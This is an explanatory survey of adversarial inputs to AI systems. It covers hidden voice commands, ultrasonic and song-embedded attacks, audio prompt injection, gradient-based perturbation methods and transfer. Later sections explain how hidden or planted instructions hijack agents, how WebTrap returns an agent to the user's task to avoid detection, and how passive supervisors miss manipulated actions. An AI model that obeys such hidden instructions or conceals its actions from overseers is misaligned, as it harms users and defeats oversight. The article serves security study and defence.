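# Human-plausible and machine-only adversarial inputs in AI security

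## What separates a human-plausible attack from a machine-only one?

An adversarial input is an input designed to make an AI system err or misbehave. Researchers have built such inputs for speech recognisers, image classifiers, chatbots and, more recently, agents, which are AI systems that act for a user by calling tools such as a browser or an email program. Some adversarial inputs seem ordinary to people, such as a story, a polite request or a sentence on the television. Others rely on details that a machine can detect but a person can't, such as a change to an image too small to see. Often a person is in the room or reading the same page, and an attack is more likely to fail if that person notices it.

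An attacker who wants the voice assistant in someone's living room to place an order has at least four ways to try.

The simplest way to give a voice assistant a command is to say it aloud, and a San Diego news anchor once did this by accident. *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reports that the anchor was commenting on a six-year-old who had ordered a dollhouse through her parents' Amazon Echo, and repeated the gist of her request on air. Echo speakers in viewers' homes registered it as a command, and a handful of owners said their devices had tried to buy dollhouses too. The anchor doubted that any purchase went through.

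A second way is to change a song. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, altered the waveforms of ordinary songs, searching step by step for a small change that made the open-source speech recogniser Kaldi transcribe a command. This worked every time when they gave Kaldi the sound file directly, and 96% of the time when they played the song through a loudspeaker. More than 200 people listened, and none made out a word of any command. The attack relied on the combination of song and change, rather than on a quiet voice under the music. When the team subtracted the original song and tested the remainder alone, the recogniser found no command.

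Some machine-only attacks sound like noise to people. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) built sounds that had the features a speech recogniser uses but few of the cues people rely on. The recogniser accepted one of these commands 82 of the 100 times it was played. People made 377 attempts to transcribe the sounds, and only one captured the meaning. People can hear the noise, but most listeners in a follow-up test did not treat it as speech.

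The fourth way is ultrasound. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a spoken command to modulate an ultrasonic tone, which shifted the command to frequencies above human hearing. Microphones are slightly non-linear, so their output contains a small term proportional to the square of the input. If the speech is m and the transmitted signal is (1 + m) times the tone, squaring gives a low-frequency part proportional to (1 + m)², or 1 + 2m + m², where the 2m term is the original speech. The device's own filter then removes the ultrasound and leaves the command. The method worked on Siri, Google Now and Alexa, among others.

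The engineered attacks used commands such as those to open a door or switch on airplane mode. An order is a similarly short command, though some phrases were harder to plant than others.

These attacks targeted older systems. Assistants now increasingly run on audio-language models, which take in sound directly and in some cases call tools, and each of the four routes has a successor that targets these models. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, placed harmful requests inside spoken stories. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, took over models with recordings that sound as if they have a faint echo. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) targets agents by adding a signal to a user's speech that is meant to pass for harmless noise. Ling,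 Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, used ordinary loudspeakers to deliver whole spoken prompts near the upper limit of human hearing.

### Two questions

Two questions separate the four routes. Can a person perceive the part of the input that causes the attack's effect? If so, does that part mean the same thing to the person as it does to the machine? Both questions are about that part alone, rather than the whole input. Everybody hears the song, but the song only carries the change that causes the effect.

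The answers combine in four ways.

| Example | Can a person perceive the working part? | Does it tell the person what it tells the machine? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken request on television; persuasive story | Yes | Yes | Human-plausible |
| Tiny change to a song or to pixels | No | No | Machine-only: imperceptible perturbation |
| Command in noise; gibberish suffix; adversarial patch | Yes | No | Machine-only: unintelligible input |
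| Speech on ultrasound; white text on white | No | Yes, once someone reveals it | Machine-only: hidden-channel input |

A human-plausible input must also seem ordinary to people in that setting. If a stranger shouts an order to a voice assistant through the letterbox, anyone at home can hear and understand it, but nobody would consider it ordinary. Such an attack relies on the owner being out, and it belongs to neither class.

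Sorting attacks into human-plausible and machine-only is a way of organising the material, and no standards body has adopted it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks on predictive AI by the stage of learning, the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the type of data, but not by what a bystander perceives. Feng and colleagues sort audio attacks by the layer at which they intervene: the words (semantic), the manner of speaking (acoustic), the waveform (signal), or the model's internal representation of the sound (embedding). That scheme is sensible for someone repairing a model, but its signal layer groups optimised, inaudible changes with plainly audible background music.

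### Earlier ways of drawing the line

The nearest precedent is a list of "action spaces", meaning the options open to an attacker, in Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It has five entries:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives a starting example that they did not choose, and may change it only in ways that no person can detect.
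- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker does not choose the starting example but may change it visibly, so long as the content survives. A photograph of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that would appear to a person to be a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run.
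- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

These spaces differ in where the attacker starts and what the attack must preserve, not in whether a person understands the input. A natural spoken request and a song with a hidden command can both count as non-suspicious, because neither would make a listener suspicious. The two questions distinguish these cases, which matters in practice because a listener who hears only a song can't object to the command hidden in it.

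*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that identify people by voice, like those banks use, and defines two properties of adversarial samples. A sample is imperceptible if people cannot distinguish it from the attacker's harmless original across a variety of listening conditions. A sample is plausible if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs for that application think it could have come from a natural source, such as a noisy phone line.

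Every imperceptible sample is plausible because it sounds the same as a recording from a natural source. But a plausible sample can differ noticeably from the original. A crackling call may seem normal to a bank's staff even though anyone could tell it from the clean original in a second. Unlike similarity to an original, plausibility also depends on the setting. A song that is unremarkable on the radio would be very odd on a bank's authentication line.

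Travers and colleagues add that imperceptibility is nearly impossible to verify, because a proper test would have to cover every kind of listener, equipment and volume. Listening tests support this. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 44% of participants could not tell an attack from the original, but many others could. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, 15% to 28% of listeners, depending on the genre, noticed something abnormal in songs meant for direct file input, and 65% did in the versions built to work through a loudspeaker. But about 40% attributed the noise to the speaker or the radio, and only about 2% to the song itself, so many listeners found the loudspeaker versions plausible even though most noticed something abnormal.

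Recent papers still confuse changes people can't hear with changes they hear but dismiss. *Piggybacking on Perception* describes its signal, in the same sentence, as imperceptibly overlaid on the user's speech and as reading like harmless noise, but people can only dismiss noise they have heard. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) states more openly that its attack aims to keep the recording usable rather than to make the change undetectable. The attack leaves noise comparable to that of a café or a street, and listeners gave the result an average quality rating of 3.01, where the paper treats anything above 3 as acceptable.

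Travers and colleagues use "plausible" to describe where a sample seems to come from, whether or not the listener understands what it does to the machine. An altered song that still passes for a song is plausible in this sense, but it is a machine-only input. "Human-plausible" is a stronger term, meaning that the person perceives the part that affects the machine, understands it and finds it ordinary.

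### Hard cases

The attack by Chen and colleagues tests that distinction better than any other. Their attacker tampers with a recording that a user will later give to an assistant, say to have a meeting transcribed. The attacker passes short stretches of the recording through filters shaped like the echo of a real room, instead of adding noise, and tunes the filters until the model misbehaves. A penalty keeps the filters close to a natural echo, so the result sounds like the same recording made somewhere with more echo.

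The measurements compare the attacked audio with an echoing version of the original, not with the original. They support the claim that the attack is plausible because it sounds like natural reverberation, but they don't show that it is imperceptible, since listeners might still be able to tell the attacked audio from the original. *ClearMask* (2025) cites older research by Haas, which found that people cannot distinguish reverberation that dies away quickly, so attacks that use short echoes may be close to imperceptible.

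The altered audio causes the model to write the attacker's instruction in its own reply, and the model may then act on that text as though the user had asked for it. The instruction is never spoken in the audio, so even a listener with perfect hearing would hear an echo but no instruction. This makes it a machine-only input, however natural it sounds. Whether it counts as an imperceptible perturbation or an unintelligible input depends on whether the listener notices the echo, but the distinction matters little.

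An attack can be machine-only because of how it is delivered, even if a person could understand its content. Suppose a web page contains a plain English sentence in white letters on a white background. A reader sees blank space, but an assistant that summarises the page from its underlying text receives the sentence with everything else. Anyone who selected the blank area with a mouse could read the sentence and understand it. Ultrasonic speech can hide a prompt in audio in a similar way. In a user study by Ling and colleagues, listeners could not distinguish playback that contained the covert prompt from playback of the background alone.

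One attack can mix the two kinds. Ling and colleagues' prompts, for example, combine readable instructions with a suffix found by automated search. In text, such suffixes usually have little linguistic meaning. Gibberish tends not to come through intact when a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, so they restricted the search to wording that does.

An adversarial patch is machine-only even though it is easy to see. It is a printed or pasted region that makes an image classifier mislabel an image. Yuan and colleagues mention early work by Brown and colleagues, who fooled classifiers by adding one universal patch to many different images. People can't tell from looking at the patch what the classifier will output, so it belongs in the same category as the burst of noise and the gibberish suffix. It can also look plausible, since people may take it for a sticker or decoration.

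Tone of voice fits the scheme less well. Feng and colleagues found that varying the language, accent, emotion or speaking rate of a harmful request can change whether a model refuses it. Such inputs are probably human-plausible, since every part of them is audible and people do speak in accents, but the accent helps the attack succeed, and no human listener would treat an accent as a reason to comply.

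### Who attacks, and with what access

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party places in material that a model processes for its user, such as a web page, an email or a recording. Some sources use the terms differently. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as a method that can achieve it, while Chen and colleagues count jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and call the third-party kind "indirect". The narrower meanings are more useful here because they make clear whom the attacker has to fool. A prompt injection may have to get past a user who is listening or reading along. A jailbreak is written by the user, so it only has to deceive anyone who reviews the conversation later.

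White-box access gives the attacker the model's parameters, which they can use to calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues tried both. They used white-box access to make an unintelligible command that got past the recogniser in 82 of 100 playings. In their black-box attack on phones, 60% of the distorted commands were accepted, but people understood 41% of them. Listeners found one distorted phrase clearer than the undistorted version, although the team had thought it unintelligible. The team notes that an attacker who already knows the phrase is a poor judge of whether others can understand it.

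An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against another. This lets an attacker with white-box access to one system threaten a system that offers none, but the results can be inconsistent. The songs that Yuan and colleagues built on Kaldi worked every time against two products of the Chinese company iFLYTEK for two of the three commands tested. The third command succeeded 66% of the time on one product and never on the other, and none of the songs they tried worked on another recogniser, DeepSpeech. In 2026 Chen and colleagues built their audio on a small model that Mistral, a French AI company, publishes for download. The audio succeeded against Mistral's hosted version in 52% to 97% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour they wanted. Against a larger Mistral model with the same audio encoder but a different language model, it succeeded in 14% to 65%. They had selected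 audio that already worked locally, so these figures measure how often working samples transfer, not how often a fresh attempt would succeed.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed or, when the attacker gets several tries at each target, the share of targets broken. Feng and colleagues compute it as is usual, with an evaluator marking each response 1 if unsafe and 0 if not, then averaging the marks. The number of tries considerably changes what the rate means. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a 10% chance becomes about 65% after ten tries. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ten open models, spoken stories succeeded for 37.6% of harmful requests and variations in the manner of speaking for 45.8%. For the speaking variations, a request counted as broken if any variant worked, an allowance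 the stories apparently did not get.

An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as success. Chen and colleagues measured both how often the attacker's text appeared in the model's reply and how often the misbehaviour followed. In trials that tried to make Mistral's small model read out a user's calendar entries and email them away, the text appeared 89% of the time, but the whole sequence ran only 59% of the time, largely because the model often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

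## How can a change that no person notices alter a model's answer?

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel, and calculates a score for each possible label. Changes too small to see in any one pixel can still alter a score, because their effects add up across all the pixels.

The simplest case is a model that only multiplies and adds. Suppose it has 10,000 input values, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and sums the results into a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". An attacker who knows the weights raises each value by 0.01 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 if its weight is negative. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together add 1.0. If the attacker chooses at random whether to raise or lower each value, most of the changes cancel out,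 and the score typically moves by only 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01.

The effect of moving the score by 1.0 depends on the scores that ordinary inputs get. If the input values vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the scores also have a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who changes each value by a hundredth of its standard deviation then pushes the score 1.0 towards the wrong side, which changes the answer for about two-thirds of inputs.

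*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small changes to many input values can add up to a large change in a model's score. With n input values and an average weight of size m, changing each value by ε moves the score by ε × m × n. A larger image has more pixels, so the same change per pixel moves the score further. In a test on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each pixel changed by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which people could see, but they could still read the digits easily. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits wrong, about the same as a network trained without noise.

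### Searching for the change

A deep network isn't a single weighted sum, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like one. The gradient plays the part of the weights. It gives, for each input value, how fast the model's loss would change if that value changed slightly, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the answer is. An attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient with the same procedure that developers use in training. The attacker's problem is then:

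maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ is the change, f is the model, y is the right label, L is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

Goodfellow and colleagues solved this in a single step, by changing every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. That was enough to turn one network's "panda" into "gibbon" with a change about as large as the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. For the weighted sum, one step gives the best possible attack. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so attackers usually take many small steps, a method called projected gradient descent:

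1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every value by a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Put any value that has moved further than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the model gives the wrong answer.

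Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write one round as x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y))), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. If the budget is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and the step is 2, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps moving up reaches 108 after four rounds. A fifth round would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. Other pixels may reverse direction between rounds.

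*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats this search as half of a larger problem, in which the developer trains the model to keep the loss low even when the attacker maximises it. The search also works on sound, where the attacker changes the samples of a waveform instead of pixels. In text, nobody can change a word by 0.01, so attackers have to search over substitutions.

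The explanation based on linearity is only partly right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network does not act as a single weighted sum all the way from the original image to the attacked one, as that explanation assumes. The network is also less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one, which is a good reason to recalculate the gradient after each step. But many small effects can still add up in a nonlinear network.

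### What the budget measures

Setting the budget requires a way to measure the size of a change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example with 10,000 values, the attack has an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 1. Changing only one value, by 1.0, also gives an L2 norm of 1, although on an image the attack would be a very faint haze and the single change would be a bright dot.

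Neither norm measures what people see. Nobody will notice if a photograph of a dark fence against a white sky shifts by one pixel, but pixels along every edge change from dark to white or white to dark, so the L-infinity norm of the shift is close to the maximum possible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight shifts and rotations, and adds that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in these norms may be "neither necessary nor sufficient" for two images to look alike. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected people's ratings of attacked images and concluded that the norms do not correlate with human judgement.

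Researchers keep using the norms largely because they are easy to calculate and enforce. A small ε shows only that the input's numerical values changed little, so finding out whether people can see the change requires testing it with viewers.

### Why the same change fools other models

A change calculated to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately and has different weights. The best-known explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that the two networks have learned the same fragile patterns from their data.

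"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget. Some useful features are not robust. They predict the label on ordinary images, but a tiny change makes them point to the wrong one. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a faint pattern that predicts equally well, even if people never use that pattern.

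To test this, they slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a standard network put it in a particular wrong class. They then gave the image that wrong label. To a person, the photographs would look mislabelled, with every dog marked "cat", for example. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 43.7% right, where guessing would get 10%. If the network had relied on the shapes people see, it would have called the dogs cats and scored below chance, so it must have learned from the tiny changes. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

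They also trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. Attacks built using the original network tended to succeed more often against the designs that learned more from these images, as the explanation predicts.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks don't work this way. Nakkiran changed the search so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong label and ten others towards the right one. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled a new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's images, with the wrong labels, got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right. These images seem to exploit quirks of one network. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied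 that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that examples which neither transfer to a new network nor teach it anything strengthen the link between transferring and teaching. That seems right, and it matters for security because an attacker without access to the target needs examples that transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the kind Nakkiran made "adversarial bugs".

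Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment also suggests that the size of the effect varies. With an L-infinity budget, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of ordinary photographs, but gave 40.4% the wrong label that had been paired with their visible content in training. It had learned more from what people see than from the hidden changes. With an L2 budget, the correct label was more common than that wrong label, at 33.2% to 27.3%.

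Other critics questioned how to interpret the result. Gabriel Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* showed that small changes can carry traces of features that people do use, which could account for some of the accuracy in the version with random labels. The version with fixed wrong labels guards against this, because a model that relied on the visible features there would mislabel the test images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on images that were mislabelled but otherwise unaltered, and it still did well on the original test images. On that view, the experiment is one case of a new model using an old model's mistakes to learn what the old model knew. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this is close to their own hypothesis, because the new model can only learn useful features.

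It is less clear that people make no use of these features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than alien patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are features, because a network cannot learn good general representations from them alone, as it should if they were as useful as ordinary features.

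A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can activate many unrelated features a little, and that the small overlaps add up to a large false signal for the target feature. This is the same effect as summing 10,000 small changes, but it occurs at each layer of the network. In toy models that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more superposition generally made the model easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, and only indirectly.

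Superposition would also explain transfer, if networks trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different networks converged. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary to cause the weakness, so their account is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a geometric explanation, in which the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the set of natural images that people would assign to it. This leaves an attacker many directions in which to find a wrong answer.

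Transfer depends on the pair of models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining strongly predicts transfer, and warns that a failed transfer may only mean that the attacker built the attack on an unsuitable model. Shared parts may also explain why Chen and colleagues' recordings kept some of their effect on the larger Mistral model. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can still make transfer more likely. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks transfer more widely when they are built on models trained to resist attacks, apparently because those models rely on broader and more meaningful parts of the image.

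### Do people share the machine's errors?

If attacks exploit real patterns in images, people might respond to them too, at least weakly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. The team added a layer to ten classifiers to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then built attacks that fooled all ten at once. Each person saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, the team turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but broke its match with the picture.

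People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points, in what appears to be the same data. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label more often than chance, which is hard to explain if the attack merely degraded the picture.

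But the changes were up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, and up to 40 in the condition with no correct label, so they were visible on the screen. Given unlimited time, people generally recognised the pictures correctly. In a later test without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of attacked cat and dog pictures and 8.9% of controls, though Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation may have covered useful parts of the picture.

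Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess a classifier's wrong answers. In eight experiments, they showed people images that had fooled a classifier, including abstract patterns, coloured static, altered digits and photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner. In most experiments, people had to pick the label the classifier had given. They reported that 81% to 98% of participants did better than chance.

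*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argues that this method measures how many people agreed with the machine, not how often they agreed. Someone who matched the machine on only 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and so would about 45% of blindfolded participants. The paper's reanalysis found much weaker agreement.

| Images and choices | Participants above chance, per Zhou and Firestone | Average agreement with the machine, per Dujmović and colleagues | Chance |
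|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, 8 images to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also depended on which wrong labels people were offered. When Dujmović and colleagues used wrong labels that shared obvious features with the image, such as an orange curve that could be a volcano or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. For static images that they made themselves, agreement was at chance. People seem to have been ruling out unlikely labels, whereas the classifiers had chosen from a thousand labels with more than 99% confidence.

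Some patches look a little like their target, and people who know the options can often guess it. A passer-by would have to recognize the target without being given options, which is much harder, but the result still makes patches a less clear example of a machine-only input than static.

Almost all of these images had visible changes. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda. Veerabadran and colleagues came closer to testing that kind of attack. They showed people two nearly identical copies of a picture, for as long as they liked, with changes of only 2 to 16 brightness levels. In one experiment, with 389 participants, each copy was altered towards a different wrong class, and people had to say, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. When the changes were 2 levels, people picked the copy altered towards the class in the question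 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to make the images picked that copy 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people is real, since it appeared in all three experiments of this kind and grew with the size of the change. But it is very small, and it showed up only when people were forced to choose between odd options. When they had to name a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. An attack this small is therefore still machine-only for someone checking an image by eye.

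It remains unclear why people and machines differ so much. Zhou and Firestone suggested that people may miss the tiniest perturbations because of the limits of eyes and screens, and that missing them is weak evidence about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that classifiers also fail on changes people can plainly see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

Recent evidence favours Dujmović and colleagues. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained to resist small perturbations. They used an image generator to find 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Then 60 people chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice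 of the other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The first of those figures is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. On every picture, one classifier had to match the person and the other had to miss, so the average across the four had to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people. Difficulty seeing the pictures can't explain that gap, because people classified them consistently.

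## Does an attacker need to be imperceptible, or only plausible?

A change that people can't detect is harder to make than one that merely raises no suspicion. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which an attacker must start from an input they didn't choose and change it undetectably. They found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had assumed a similar attacker, who receives an ordinary input at random and may change it only within a small perturbation budget.

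The most common example in those papers was a stop sign that an attacker alters very slightly, so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. But an attacker who wants a crash has no reason to keep the change small. They could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light, from any angle and against any model. The makers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over.

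In a second scenario, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. Pirates do this in practice, for example by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers can see that the picture is altered, but they don't mind as long as they can follow the fight.

An attack on a voice assistant comes closer to needing concealment. An attacker might use a voicemail or a television advertisement to make a smart speaker buy something or unlock a door. Concealment matters only if somebody is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud, since confirming it would largely defeat the purpose of hiding it. Even then, the sound only has to seem innocent. The attacker can choose any sound, so the listener has no original to compare it with.

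An attack that fools only the machine is sometimes less useful to the attacker than one that also fools people. Suppose a forger alters a cheque so that a bank's software reads a larger sum than a person would. A teller who looks at the image will notice the mismatch, and the bank will reverse the payment. A traditional forgery might fool the teller too. Patterned glasses may fool a face recognition camera at a guarded door, but a good prosthetic disguise might fool the guard as well.

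Gilmer and colleagues accepted that an attacker can deny a less noticeable attack more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually use a visible one instead.

### Reasons to study small changes anyway

One reason is that small changes are easy to score. If a change is small enough, the right answer stays the same, so a program can test a model on thousands of altered images without anyone looking at them. With larger changes, a person may have to decide what each picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues chose small perturbations in 2014 as a toy problem that could be scored this way, and hoped that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems. The test is also demanding, because it searches for the worst change within the size limit instead of a typical one.

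By 2018 that hope had not worked out. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken while staying within its limit on how much an image could be changed. They ignored the limit and altered only the background, so that a person could still read every digit, and the defended model got none of them right. They also drew random lines across the images, which required no knowledge of the model, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

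Goodfellow, also one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about defences that make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The others argued that these defences make the model less secure, because an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Attacks that follow the gradient often meet those conditions. On this view, the value of a defence depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

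Goodfellow's point is a good reason to worry about attacks that follow the gradient, but it doesn't justify requiring the changes to be invisible. The same search also works, usually better, when larger changes are allowed.

As Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged, newer systems might also create cases that didn't exist in 2018. The tampered recordings that Chen and colleagues built in 2026 may be one example. The victim, who gives the recording to an assistant, may have been at the meeting and may remember how it sounded. But few people would remember how much echo a room had. If the victim kept the original file, a program could compare the two and find any change, however quiet. Strict imperceptibility would therefore help the attacker only against someone who has the original and compares the two by ear.

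People who alter their own recordings to prevent voice cloning have a better reason than attackers to keep the change small, because they want people to keep listening to them. Even so, the altered recording only needs to sound acceptable, not identical to the original. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tests its attack as this kind of protection, with speakers adding the signal to their speech before publishing it. Across three cloning systems, the average word error rate of the cloned speech rose from 4.3% to 69.6%, and its similarity to the speaker's voice fell from 0.74 to 0.28.

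The same paper describes a case in which noticing the attack may not help. A court may have to keep a particular recording as evidence, so nobody can replace it with a clean one. In the paper's tests, removing noise did not reliably restore the words.

### Who is there to notice?

When the attacker is the user, there is nobody else to deceive. A thief who holds up a mask to unlock a stolen phone doesn't care how the mask looks, and a jailbreak written in gibberish is as useful to the attacker as one written as a persuasive story. Concealment helps only if the company's staff later review the input, when it may delay them from closing the account or fixing the weakness.

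Concealment matters most when a third party attacks someone who is listening or reading, because the victim may be able to stop the attack. How much it matters depends on how quickly the victim can act. The television viewers whose speakers tried to order dollhouses could hear the news anchor who triggered them, and they could cancel any purchase. A burglar, however, may need a door to stay unlocked for only a few seconds. The attacker has to avoid suspicion until it is too late to intervene, and any sound that fits the setting is enough.

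Viewers of a pirated stream are on the attacker's side, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding the change from them. But the picture must be good enough for them to enjoy the match, or they will leave. Other audiences are neutral, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example of someone who harasses a person by posting intimate pictures of them and has to get past an automatic filter. The pictures must still clearly show that person, but visible editing doesn't defeat the purpose. Hiding the edits helps only to the extent that viewers would otherwise report the post.

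Agents often work unattended, and an attacker then gains little by hiding instructions from the user. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests web agents mainly on instructions planted in web pages, which the agent comes across while doing a harmless task for the user. The user may never see those pages. *VPI-Bench* (2025) puts its instructions in plain view on the screen, to make agents do things such as delete files or email private data, and leaves hiding them from users to future work. A website's owner who spots such text can still remove it.

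The user does see the result, so an agent that abandons a hotel booking to send emails may give the attack away, however well the attacker hid the instruction. The attack in *WebTrap* (2026) therefore guides the agent back to the user's task after the agent has carried out the attacker's.

If someone supervises the agent, hiding the instruction becomes useful again, because the supervisor may be looking at the same page. But supervision can be quite passive. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing an agent on websites with manipulative designs. The participants watched a video of the agent's work, and letting it play on counted as approval. Manipulative designs are meant to influence people who can see them, so a supervisor may see everything and still approve the wrong action.

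### What listeners find abnormal

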